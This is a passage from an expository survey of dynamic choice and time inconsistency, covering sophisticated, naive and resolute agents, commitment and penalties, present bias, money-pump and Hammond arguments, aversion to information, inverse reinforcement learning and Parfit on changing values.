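In general, no fixed set of weights can reproduce a sophisticated agent's choices. Lattimore and Hutter show this by changing one number in their example. If the agent can take only 1 point on Tuesday instead of 3, it will wait for Wednesday, because waiting is worth 6 and taking the point is worth 3. On Monday it therefore goes on instead of stopping. In both versions, it can stop for 4 points, or go on and wait for 1, 1 and 3. An agent with fixed weights would rank these two options the same way in both versions. The sophisticated agent chooses differently because the number of points it could take on Tuesday has changed, even though it takes them in neither version.

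Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari pointed out in 1973 that working backwards can fail to produce a plan when the agent chooses amounts from a continuous range. They looked instead for an equilibrium among the agent's selves. An agent that may go on forever has no last step to work backwards from. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a subgame-perfect policy still exists for such an agent under the same conditions that guarantee it an optimal policy.

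The proof uses shortened versions of the game, in which all rewards after some step are zero. Working backwards gives a subgame-perfect policy for each version. By compactness, a subsequence of these policies converges to a single policy as the cutoff moves later. If some self could gain by departing from that limit policy, it could also gain by departing from the policy for a game cut off late enough, because the missing rewards would be worth less than the gain. But no self can gain by departing from a subgame-perfect policy, so the limit policy must be subgame-perfect too.

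In continuous time, an agent's action at a single instant has no effect on its total reward, so no self could gain by changing only that action. Tomas Björk, Mariana Khapko and Agatha Murgoci therefore let the agent change its actions over a short interval. A policy is an equilibrium if the gain from any such change, per unit of time, is zero or negative in the limit as the interval shrinks. They find these policies by extending Bellman's equation to a system of equations that also describes how earlier selves would value the agent's later actions.

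### Two equilibria and no way to choose

Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the present step and the next. If it is naive, it waits forever. A sophisticated version will collect its reward, but it has two subgame-perfect policies that differ in when it does so. Each self should wait if the next self will collect, because the reward will be larger, and should collect if the next self will wait, because it doesn't care about anything later. Collecting and waiting must therefore alternate. Under one policy, the agent would collect at any odd step, so it gets 1/2 at the first step. Under the other, it would collect at any even step, so it gets 2/3 at the second.

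Cutting the game short doesn't help choose between the two policies. The self at the last step always collects, so ending the game after an odd step gives the first policy and ending it after an even step gives the second.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could choose the policy that gives 2/3, because it moves first. But if every self can choose in this way, the agent would again wait forever. At the second step, it would rather switch to collecting at odd steps, because it could then wait for 3/4. At the third step, it would switch back. Lattimore and Hutter leave open which equilibrium a rational agent should choose, and regard the difficulty as a reason to give agents time-consistent weights.

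Ties can cause similar trouble even in short problems. When a fence painted in dry weather was worth 12 points, the today-first householder was indifferent on a dry Saturday between painting and resting. Two policies are then sophisticated. In one, she buys paint and uses it if it is dry. In the other, she goes to the cinema and would rest on Saturday even if there were paint in the house. An equal mix of the two is not sophisticated, because if she has only an even chance of painting on a dry morning, buying paint is worth 3.9 on Friday, so she should always go to the cinema, which is worth 4. Skalse and Abate find the same problem under hyperbolic discounting. They single out one sophisticated policy by assuming that the agent chooses among all tied actions with equal probability.

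### Paying to remove an option

The sophisticated agent in the three-day example gets 8 by stopping, but it could get 9 if it were unable to take the 3 points on Tuesday. Since Monday's reward has a weight of 2, the agent would give up as much as half a point on Monday to remove that option. The naive and resolute agents would give up nothing because both already expect to wait, though only the resolute agent will.

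A penalty can be as effective as removing the option. On Tuesday, each point received that day counts as 3, so the agent values taking the 3 points at 9 and waiting at 6. A fine of slightly more than 1 point is therefore enough to make it wait, and it never incurs the fine. If the fine is 0.9, the agent takes the 3 points and incurs the fine, which leaves it with only 4.1 by Monday's weights. An agent that underestimates its later impatience may choose too small a fine, as may have happened with the Philippine savers who defaulted despite penalties they had chosen themselves.

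Strotz chose to receive his salary in twelve instalments a year instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought the real puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often, and his answer was uncertainty. Suppose there is a chance $q$ that Wednesday's 3 points will not arrive, and the agent will find out on Tuesday. If it has bound itself to wait whatever happens, its plan is worth

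$$9(1-q) + 3q = 9 - 6q$$

so stopping on Monday is better if $q$ is above 1/6. A contract that released the agent when the reward fell through would be worth 9 − 4q, which is better than stopping as long as $q$ is below 1/4. But someone would have to write the exception into the contract and check whether it applied, and people can seldom foresee every exception they will need.

People can also bind themselves in ways that favour the present. Strotz's examples include buying a car with nothing to pay for two months, and the United States Army's offer of a furlough that began on the day a recruit enlisted. He was inclined to let people make binding decisions about their own spending only if the decisions took effect a couple of years later, because he trusted people to weigh two later years, such as 1960 and 1970, fairly against each other but not against the present.

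An agent may even pay to remove an option that it would never take. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) models a person as a deliberate planner who needs effort to overrule an impulsive system. The planner values a kale smoothie at 1 and a doughnut at −1, while the impulsive system values the smoothie at 0 and the doughnut at 1. Suppose the effort of overruling the impulse lowers the value of her choice by 1. With both snacks available, she chooses the smoothie, which is then worth 1 − 1 = 0 to her. Without the doughnut, there would be no impulse to overrule and the smoothie would be worth 1. She would therefore pay to have the doughnut taken away, although she was not going to eat it.

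If she would lose 3 units by overruling the impulse, she eats the doughnut today. She may still order a smoothie for tomorrow, because the impulsive system gives tomorrow's snack less weight than the planner does and so is easier to overrule.

### When foresight makes things worse

Knowing what it will do later helps an agent only in some cases. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) shows that this depends on whether an activity brings a sacrifice or a reward first. In its example, a cinema shows films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 on four successive Saturdays. A person with a present bias of β = 1/2 counts future films at half their value. In one version, she has to write a report on one of the Saturdays and miss that day's film. In the other, she has a coupon for only one film.

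| Person | Film missed for the report | Film seen with the coupon |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 3 | 13 |
| Naive | 13 | 8 |
| Sophisticated | 5 | 3 |

The naive person keeps putting off the report, because missing next week's film always seems less bad than missing today's. The sophisticated person knows that on the third Saturday she would put it off again and miss the film worth 13. On the second Saturday she counts that loss as 6.5, so she writes the report then and misses a film worth 5.

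With the coupon, the same foresight makes her worse off. On the third Saturday she would see the film worth 8, because waiting for the best one counts as only 6.5. Knowing this, on the second Saturday she would compare 5 now with 4 for waiting, and go then. On the first Saturday she therefore compares 3 now with 2.5 for waiting, and goes at once. The naive person expects to wait for the best film, so she doesn't go until the third Saturday.

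A small present bias can cause a large loss. Suppose the coupon is valid for twenty weeks, each film is 10% better than the last, and β is 0.9. Next week's film then always counts for 0.99 times as much as this week's. The sophisticated person knows that if she waited she would go next week, so she goes to the first film. The naive person goes in the nineteenth week, to a film 5.6 times as good as the first. O'Donoghue and Rabin find that a small bias can severely harm only sophisticated people when rewards come first, and only naive people when costs come first.

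In both cases, the sophisticated person acts no later than the naive one, because she expects less from waiting. She may even act earlier than someone with no bias. Suppose she has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. It will be worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 on the other days, and she will miss sports broadcasts worth 3, 8 and 13 respectively. Someone with no bias writes it on Saturday, for a net value of 10. The sophisticated person with β = 1/2 knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, so she writes it on Friday, which an observer could easily mistake for unusual patience.

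### Keeping a resolution

The resolute agent gets 9 by Monday's weights without paying for a contract. Its reason to wait is less clear once Tuesday has come. It can take the 3 points, it now values them more than waiting, and nothing it does can change what happened on Monday.

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter on his argument, explains that he wants a plan the agent can defend both when making it and when carrying it out. Planning saves resources that the agent values at both times, such as what it would otherwise spend on contracts and penalties. In the three-day example, both selves do better if the agent is resolute rather than sophisticated. Monday's self gets 9 instead of 8, and Tuesday's gets 6 instead of 0. If Monday's self could not trust Tuesday's self to wait, it would stop and leave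 Tuesday's self nothing.

The obvious reply is that Tuesday's self can do better still by taking the 3 points, for a value of 9, because it already has the benefit of Monday's trust, whether or not it deserved that trust. The agent is in much the same position as in Newcomb's problem, with Monday's self as the predictor. McClennen's argument is therefore a good reason to want to be resolute, but it is disputed whether it is also a reason to wait on Tuesday.

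The argument also doesn't cover every plan. Skalse and Abate describe a person who can buy a gym membership, with a utility of −1, and then either exercise, with a utility of −16, or go home. Exercising brings a benefit of 30 one step later. She discounts hyperbolically, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At the start, she wants to buy the membership and exercise, because that is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. At the gym, she wants to go home, because exercising is now worth −16 + 15 = −1. If she were sophisticated, she would not have joined, and her second self would have had 0. If she is resolute, her second self gets −1, so the plan that benefits her first self leaves her second self worse off.

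Other defences do not require both selves to gain. The philosopher Richard Holton argues that it can be rational not to reconsider a resolution, since a person makes one because she expects temptation to change her judgement. This helps if she can avoid reconsidering, but it helps less once she has reconsidered and thinks that waiting is the worse choice.

Sun argues in *The Normative Power of Resolutions* that making a resolution creates a new reason to act, much as making a promise does. In the three-day example, this reason would have to be worth at least 3 units on Tuesday to make up the difference between 9 and 6. Critics object that a person could then make any action rational just by resolving to do it. One possible answer is that a resolution, like a promise, gives a person some reason to act, but other reasons can outweigh it. The comparison with promises is weaker when it comes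 to release, because someone who makes a resolution can apparently release herself from it, while only the person who received a promise can release the person who made it.

*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, does not require the agent to have made a resolution. At every history, the agent works out which policy would have been best according to its initial beliefs, and follows that policy. Such an agent would pay in counterfactual mugging, even if it had never thought about the problem before the coin landed. Kosoy's update rule has a similar effect for an agent that plans for the worst case. Defenders argue that the agent gets the benefits of every commitment it would have wanted to make, without needing the chance to make it. The objection to resolute choice applies here too, because when the agent acts, it may know that the branch it is making a sacrifice for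 did not occur.

The initial point of view may also be a poor one. An agent can't plan for things it has never imagined, such as the neighbour with the spraying machine. If its values change as well as its beliefs, it also needs a reason to give its earliest values priority. In the three-day example, an agent that came into existence on Tuesday would have no earlier plan, and keeping resolutely to its first plan would mean taking the 3 points.

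### What an observer can infer

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to work out an agent's goals from its actions. Skalse and Abate prove that naive, sophisticated and resolute agents all follow optimal policies if they discount geometrically, so an observer doesn't need to know which kind of agent it is watching. If they discount in another way, two agents can share the same goals but act differently, or act alike while having different goals.

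The gym gives an example of the latter. We now suppose that the person described above is naive, and compare them with someone who doesn't discount, enjoys being a member and gets nothing from exercise.

| Reward | Would-be exerciser | Person who likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefit afterwards | 30 | 0 |

Both buy a membership and go home. At the start, both prefer buying to going home by a margin of 1, and at the gym both prefer going home to exercising by the same margin. If people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, these two will also make the same mistakes equally often. An observer could not tell them apart by their actions in this setting, however long they watched. Yet an assistant that cared about their undiscounted rewards should encourage the would-be exerciser to exercise and leave the other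 person alone.

Skalse and Abate show that this problem arises for all three types of agent when they choose better actions more often but not always, in tasks of limited length where the agent has some influence on what happens next. Whatever the agent's true rewards are, some other rewards would produce exactly the same behavior but make a different policy optimal under geometric discounting. This holds even if the observer knows the agent's type and weights, as long as the geometric factor γ differs from the weight the agent gives the next step relative to the present one.

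Peysakhovich finds that standard methods, which assume that people are consistent, can misread the goals of people who have to overrule their impulses and recommend changes that leave them worse off. People who never revise their plans may still have changing tastes. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* studies such people and offers tests for their behavior.

An observer can learn more by changing the options. If the benefit of exercise came immediately, the would-be exerciser would exercise, since 30 is more than 16, and the other person would still go home. The economist Freeman shows that adding an opportunity to complete a task can also separate naive people from sophisticated ones, even if they don't use that opportunity.

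The films illustrate both effects. If the coupon is not valid on the third Saturday, the sophisticated person waits for the best film, because she knows she won't be tempted to use the coupon that day. If it becomes valid on that day too, she goes on the first Saturday. Now suppose a naive person has to write the report but can't do it on the second Saturday. She writes it on the first, because missing a film worth 3 seems less bad than missing one worth 8 two weeks later, which she counts as 4. If the second Saturday becomes available, she plans to write the report then, but keeps putting it off until the last Saturday.

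## Is it irrational to be time-inconsistent?

The sophisticated person with a cinema coupon saw a film worth 3, although the same coupon could have bought her one worth 13. She predicted her own behavior correctly and made no mistake in arithmetic. If she was irrational, the fault must lie in her preferences. The usual argument that it does has two premises:

1. For any time-inconsistent agent, there is some series of choices in which the agent approves of each step as it takes it, yet ends up with something worse by its own standards than it could have had.
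2. A rational agent that knows in advance what choices it will face never ends up in this position.

It follows that rational agents are time-consistent.

### A sure loss

Suppose the person who weights money t days away by 1/(1 + t) owns a claim to 100 dollars on day 30. On day 0, a trader offers to exchange it for a claim to 110 dollars on day 31, for a 10-cent fee. The old claim is worth 3.23 dollars to her and the new one 3.44, so she accepts. On day 30, the trader offers her 60 dollars immediately for the new claim. She sells, because the 110 dollars are still a day away and worth only 55 dollars to her.

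If she had refused both trades, she would have had 100 dollars on day 30. Instead she has 60, and she has also lost the 10 cents. She has less money on two dates and more on none, so she is worse off under any discount weights. The trader can't do the same to a geometric discounter. If she prefers 110 dollars to 100 dollars a day earlier, she still does on day 30, so she won't sell the 110 dollars for less than 100.

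A sophisticated person would foresee the sale and refuse the first trade, but the trader can still profit from her. Suppose she already owns the claim to 110 dollars and knows that the trader will offer 60 for it on day 30. She expects to accept, so the claim is worth 60/31, or 1.94, to her now. If she could not sell it, it would be worth 3.44. She will therefore pay the trader a dollar today to make the claim unsaleable, even though she could keep both the dollar and the claim by refusing the offer on day 30.

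In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses a similar early payment against people whose preferences form a cycle. A new professor prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges 20 dollars for each of three swaps, from A to C to B and back to A, so the professor ends up with the original contract, having paid 60 dollars. A professor who knows that there will be three offers can avoid this by stopping after the first. But the dean can begin by asking for 20 dollars to leave contract A alone and, if the professor refuses, offer B and then C. A professor who still had A at the last offer would swap it for C. Since the professor prefers B to C, they would accept B at the offer before. The first choice is therefore between paying 20 dollars to keep A and ending up with B, and a professor who prefers A to B by a large enough margin will pay.

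Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole tree in advance, because losing to someone better informed doesn't show that the agent is irrational. The professor's payment may even be sensible, given what would happen after a refusal. Gustafsson criticizes the preferences that make it sensible.

One objection is that the second premise rules out too much. If there is no last offer, even someone who prefers more money to less can do badly by accepting every improvement, like the agent that always waited for a larger reward and never stopped. Gustafsson replies that such a person isn't rationally required to accept every offer. If she foresaw that she would accept them all and end up with a loss, she would refuse the first one.

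*Money Pump with Foresight* questions whether someone who can be exploited must be irrational. It describes an exploiter who succeeds against people who look ahead, but only by being persistent. It compares this with a series of bets against someone whose present probabilities don't fit the ones she expects to hold later.

A further difficulty arises when the agent's tastes change. Gustafsson holds preferences fixed, but the woman who sold her claim for 60 dollars weighed the two days differently on day 30 than on day 0. The trader could have made the same profit from a couple if a patient husband had made the first trade and his impatient wife the second. We would not conclude that either was irrational.

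The argument is therefore stronger against unstable attitudes to risk, where tastes stay the same. Gustafsson considers someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-third chance of $3 million to a two-thirds chance of $1 million. Like the Allais choices, these preferences violate the independence axiom.

Suppose a time-inconsistent planner has a ticket for a two-stage lottery. She has a two-thirds chance of reaching the second stage, where she has an even chance of winning 3 million. If she gets there, someone will offer her 1 million for the ticket, and she knows she will accept. The ticket therefore gives her a two-thirds chance of 1 million. She prefers the one-third chance of 3 million that she would have without the offer, so she will pay a small sum, say 100 dollars, to have the offer withdrawn. Whatever the outcome of the lottery, she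 ends up 100 dollars poorer than if she had refused to sell.

### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond reached a similar conclusion without assuming an exploiter. His argument began with an example from 1976, which Lotito works through in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. A man would most like to take a drug for a while and stop before it harms him. His second choice is to abstain, and his last is to become an addict. Once he has started, he will prefer addiction to stopping, so he becomes an addict if he is naive and abstains if he is sophisticated. If he could choose among the three outcomes at the start, he would take the drug and stop. What he gets therefore depends on how his choices are arranged in time, even though the same three outcomes are available in each case.

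Hammond's theorem of 1988 concerns a rule that gives the acceptable actions at every decision point of every tree. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, states three main premises:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule covers every logically possible finite tree, including trees that nobody will ever face.
- *Consistency in subtrees*: at any decision point, the rule recommends what it would recommend if the tree began there. Past choices, risks the agent has already survived and branches that did not occur count for nothing, unless they affect the consequences still ahead.
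- *Consequentialism*: if two trees offer the same possible probability distributions over consequences, the rule leads to the same distributions in both, whatever the shape of the trees.

The terms can be confusing, because Sarin and Wakker used "consequentialism" for something close to Hammond's consistency in subtrees.

An agent that satisfies these premises ranks all probability distributions in a single order and obeys the independence axiom, but it need not maximise expected utility. For example, it could try to make the best outcome as likely as possible and consider other outcomes only to break ties. Hammond excludes such agents by adding a premise of *continuity*, which rules out sudden jumps in what is acceptable as probabilities change gradually. With this premise added, the agent must maximise expected utility.

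The lottery ticket shows where the independence axiom comes from. In the first tree, the woman chooses now between a one-third chance of 3 million and a two-thirds chance of 1 million. In the second, she has a two-thirds chance of reaching a point where she chooses between a certain 1 million and an even chance of 3 million. In the third, she makes that choice immediately. Consequentialism requires her to choose the same final odds in the first two trees. Consistency in subtrees requires her to make the same choice at the decision point in the second tree as in the third. Her preferences in the first and third trees conflict, so she has to violate one of these premises in the second tree.

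| Type of agent | First tree | Second tree, if she gets to choose | Third tree | Premise she breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive or sophisticated | Chance of 3 million | 1 million | 1 million | Consequentialism |
| Resolute | Chance of 3 million | Chance of 3 million | 1 million | Consistency in subtrees |

Hammond calls consistency in subtrees almost a tautology, because an agent that has reached a decision point faces only the rest of the tree. But a resolute person denies, without contradicting herself, that the rest of the tree is all that matters.

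*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) presents the theorem as a condition for avoiding predictable regret. Hammond illustrates this with an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A car costs $2,134.56, or $2,228.41 with a radio, and the buyer is inclined to add the radio because the extra cost seems small beside the total. Then he realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. Ordering the radio would be a mistake he could have recognised in advance, unlike a sensible bet that happens to lose. Hammond's condition rules out the preferences in the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes, as well as preferences that leave some options incomparable.

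The theorem's force depends on what counts as a consequence. Hammond is willing to include anything that matters, even whether the agent has honoured a resolution. He admits that this can make consequentialism a tautology, but he would rather debate which consequences are relevant.

Suppose the woman with the ticket would find winning nothing worse if she had refused a sure million. She values 3 million at 2.2, 1 million at 1, nothing at 0, and nothing after such a refusal at −0.5. She then prefers the sure million (1) to the even chance of 3 million (0.85), and the one-third chance of 3 million (0.73) to the two-thirds chance of 1 million (0.67), so both preferences maximise her expected utility. She would still pay the 100 dollars to have the offer withdrawn, but the money would now buy her something, because refusing the offer herself would expose her to regret. Both Hammond's theorem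 and the exploitation argument therefore need some limit on what an agent may reasonably care about.

### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that an agent that violates the independence axiom should continue to take account of past risks, rejecting the assumption that they no longer count. When the woman reaches the second stage, she should judge her options as she did at the start, with the one-third chance of elimination still in the calculation. She then keeps the ticket as planned and has no reason to pay anyone to withdraw the offer.

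Fairness provides a persuasive example of a past chance that matters. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson discuss a case from the economist Peter Diamond. Someone has to give an indivisible good to Robbie or Bobbie, who deserve it equally, and prefers tossing a fair coin to picking one of them. Bradley and Stefánsson explain this by supposing that a 50% chance of getting the good is worth more than half as much as getting it for certain. For example, if the value of a chance is the square root of its probability, picking one person is worth 1 and tossing the coin is worth √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41.

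Now suppose the coin favours Bobbie. If only the future counted, the choice would be the same as before the toss, so tossing again would seem better than giving Bobbie the good, and no toss would ever settle who gets it. The sensible course is to give Bobbie the good, because Robbie has already had a fair chance.

Hammond could reply that "Bobbie gets it after a fair toss" is a different consequence from "Bobbie gets it". The history then matters because it is part of the outcome's description, and he can keep all the premises. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to redescribe the outcomes in this way. They conclude that someone who values chances like this need not be dynamically inconsistent.

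Machina's rule is harder to defend for the lottery ticket, because there the woman owes nobody a fair chance. Suppose her twin, who has the same wealth and tastes, is offered the same choice between 1 million and an even chance of 3 million, but without an earlier stage. Under Machina's rule, the twin takes the million and the woman gambles. They differ only in that the woman has been through an earlier draw, which does not affect what either can now win. Someone who cares about the overall risk in a plan may accept this result, but anyone who thinks the twins have the same reasons for choosing will not.

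There is also a question of where the tree begins. Border and Segal (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*, prove that under Machina's definition, preferences that vary smoothly with probabilities come as close as one likes to expected utility after a sufficiently improbable event. The agent that scores a plan by its mean minus its variance illustrates this. Suppose it reaches a branch with probability $p$, where it receives an uncertain amount $X$, and otherwise gets nothing. The score of its plan is

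$$p\,E[X - X^2] + p^2\,(E[X])^2$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, the second term is usually negligible. On this branch the agent chooses almost exactly as if it were maximising the expected value of the utility function $X - X^2$.

An adult has reached her present situation through a long series of risks, and at birth the probability of this exact situation was tiny. If all those risks still count in her choices, she should behave almost like an expected-utility maximiser, and she loses most of the attitude to risk that Machina wanted to protect. She can keep that attitude by counting only recent risks, but she then needs a reason to start counting from a particular date.

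### Keeping to a plan and planning around change

McClennen's resolute agent also keeps the ticket. Gustafsson objects that however a plan might produce this behavior, it doesn't rescue the original preferences. If the woman still prefers the sure million when the offer comes, she is choosing against her own preference by refusing, even though it was a good idea to plan to refuse. If adopting the plan changes her preferences, she has escaped the loss by giving up the preferences she was trying to defend. If the plan makes her unable to sell, she had a way of binding herself that the original tree didn't include. If she cares about keeping to the plan for its own sake, Gustafsson thinks she is treating a past decision as a reason when it no longer is one.

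The last objection is the most open to dispute, since many people think that a past promise or resolution gives them a reason to act. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) considers the woman's ultimate aims. If she cares about the risks she faces for their own sake, losing 100 dollars doesn't prove that she has failed by her own standards, because money wasn't all she wanted. If she cares about risk only as a means to good outcomes, she can avoid the loss without adopting the independence axiom.

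A sophisticated agent accepts that its preferences will conflict and chooses the best plan it can given that conflict. The person who paid a dollar to make her claim unsaleable raised its present value by $1.50, so the payment was worthwhile given what she expected to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes such problems as ones in which each choice seems to suit a person's concerns but the series of choices serves those concerns badly.

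Gustafsson would agree that the payment was sensible and still blame the preferences that made it necessary. But having to pay is not always a sign of irrationality. Someone with a poor memory has to buy a notebook, and we don't call her irrational for that. The exploitation argument shows that inconsistent preferences can cost a person money, but showing that they are irrational requires a further reason to treat them as more like contradictory beliefs than like a poor memory.

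### Refusing free information

A common complaint about inconsistent agents is that they sometimes pay to remain ignorant. An agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule has no reason to do so in ordinary cases, as Jack Good proved in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. If $U(a \mid o)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ after observation $o$, then

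$$\max_a \sum_o p(o)\,U(a \mid o) \;\le\; \sum_o p(o)\,\max_a U(a \mid o)$$

The agent has to choose one action for all observations on the left, but can choose a separate action for each on the right. It could still choose the same action every time, so it can't do worse by seeing the observation first. For the householder, buying paint was worth 8.4 when she could wait to see the weather, but 6.8 when she had to commit on Friday.

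Schwarz warns in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the conclusion is false without further assumptions. For instance, the information must not affect the events the agent is betting on, and the agent must expect to respond to it well. The evidential agents in Newcomb's problem paid not to look into the box because looking would stop their choice from being evidence of its contents.

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues for the converse, that anyone who violates the independence axiom will sometimes decline free information. The woman with the lottery preferences is an example. Suppose she can choose between the million and the gamble either before or after she learns whether she has reached the second stage. If she chooses before, she will choose the gamble, which gives her a one-third chance of 3 million. If she chooses after, she will take the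 million, which gives her a two-thirds chance of 1 million overall. She prefers the one-third chance of 3 million, so she declines the free information.

Wakker assumes that she can foresee her later choice, not that she approves of it in advance. He also assumes that the news changes only her probabilities. People may avoid information for other reasons, such as fear of bad news, and Wakker would include these reasons in the description of the problem. He concedes that this may look circular, and that one could read his argument as a proposal about how decision theory should describe choices. The argument doesn't apply to a resolute agent or one that follows Machina's rule, since either would keep to the gamble after hearing the news.

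Present-biased people can have a similar reason to avoid information. Suppose the householder with today-first weighting will be offered a rich dinner on Saturday. Eating it would give her 5 points of pleasure that day and either 8 or 16 points of discomfort on Sunday, with equal probability. A free test on Friday would tell her which. Without the test, on Saturday she counts the expected discomfort of 12 as 6 and declines the dinner. If the test shows that the discomfort will be 8, she counts it as 4 and eats. On Friday she gives both days a weight of 1/2, so she values this dinner at 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. The test has an even chance of leading to it, so she would give up to 0.75 points on Friday to avoid the test.

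The test itself is harmless, but she avoids it because it would give her Saturday self an excuse, just as other sophisticated agents pay to remove options that would tempt them. Aversion to information therefore adds little to the case against someone who already accepts paying for commitment. It does make the harm of inconsistency more vivid, because the information may be about something more serious than a dinner.

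### Which self has authority

When an agent's standards change, it is unclear what "worse by its own standards" means. The woman who sold her claim for 60 dollars is clearly worse off, because her weights at both dates agree. In the three-day example, Monday's weights favour waiting over taking the 3 points on Tuesday, by 9 to 5, while Tuesday's weights favour taking the points, by 9 to 6. Neither choice is worse by both standards, so the exploitation argument gives no reason to side with Monday.

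Economists who study present bias often side with the earlier self. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge outcomes from a point before any reward is immediate, so they treat the extra weight on the present as an error. By this measure, the sophisticated person with the coupon lost 10 points. One argument for this view is that under today-first weighting, all of a person's earlier selves give Saturday and Sunday equal weight, and only her Saturday self disagrees. But the number of earlier selves depends on how finely we divide time, and it is not obvious that the majority should decide. The earlier selves may be calmer, but they may also underestimate how tiring the work will be or how hungry she will feel.

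Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious criterion in 2009. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another only if she would never choose the other when both are available, whatever the circumstances. This avoids deciding which self is right, but it often leaves options unranked, such as waiting and taking the 3 points in the three-day example.

The choice of standard affects policy. Yuengert points out that models of internal conflict give a reason to limit access to addictive goods that models of rational addiction don't. A ban would make the potential addict abstain, which he prefers at the start to becoming an addict. The later self who would have preferred addiction never exists, so in that respect the ban frustrates nobody's actual wishes. But the ban would also take an option away from someone who could have stopped in time.

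In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit questions whether reason requires people to care equally about all parts of their lives. He considers the common view that people may give special weight to a pain because it will be theirs, but not because it is happening now. Parfit argues that this position is unstable. If reasons can depend on who someone is, a defender of the common view has to explain why they can't also depend on when it is. Parfit still considers some patterns of concern irrational. He imagines a man who cares about his pleasures and pains except on future Tuesdays, and who would therefore choose agony on a future Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this is irrational because nothing about Tuesdays makes pain matter less.

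Changes in values are harder to assess than changes in impatience. In one of Parfit's examples, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent even if he later asks her to, and in middle age he does ask her.

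The older man may have made no error of fact or logic. He values different things now, and he can say that his youthful ideals have no more claim on him than a stranger's. Parfit thinks that his wife could still reasonably feel bound by her promise, as if she had made it to a different person who can no longer release her. She could also reasonably ask why he changed his mind. If he has learned that the peasants would soon lose the land to moneylenders, his younger self might have wanted her to consent. But if he has just grown used to the prospect of being rich, this is the change he asked her to protect him from.
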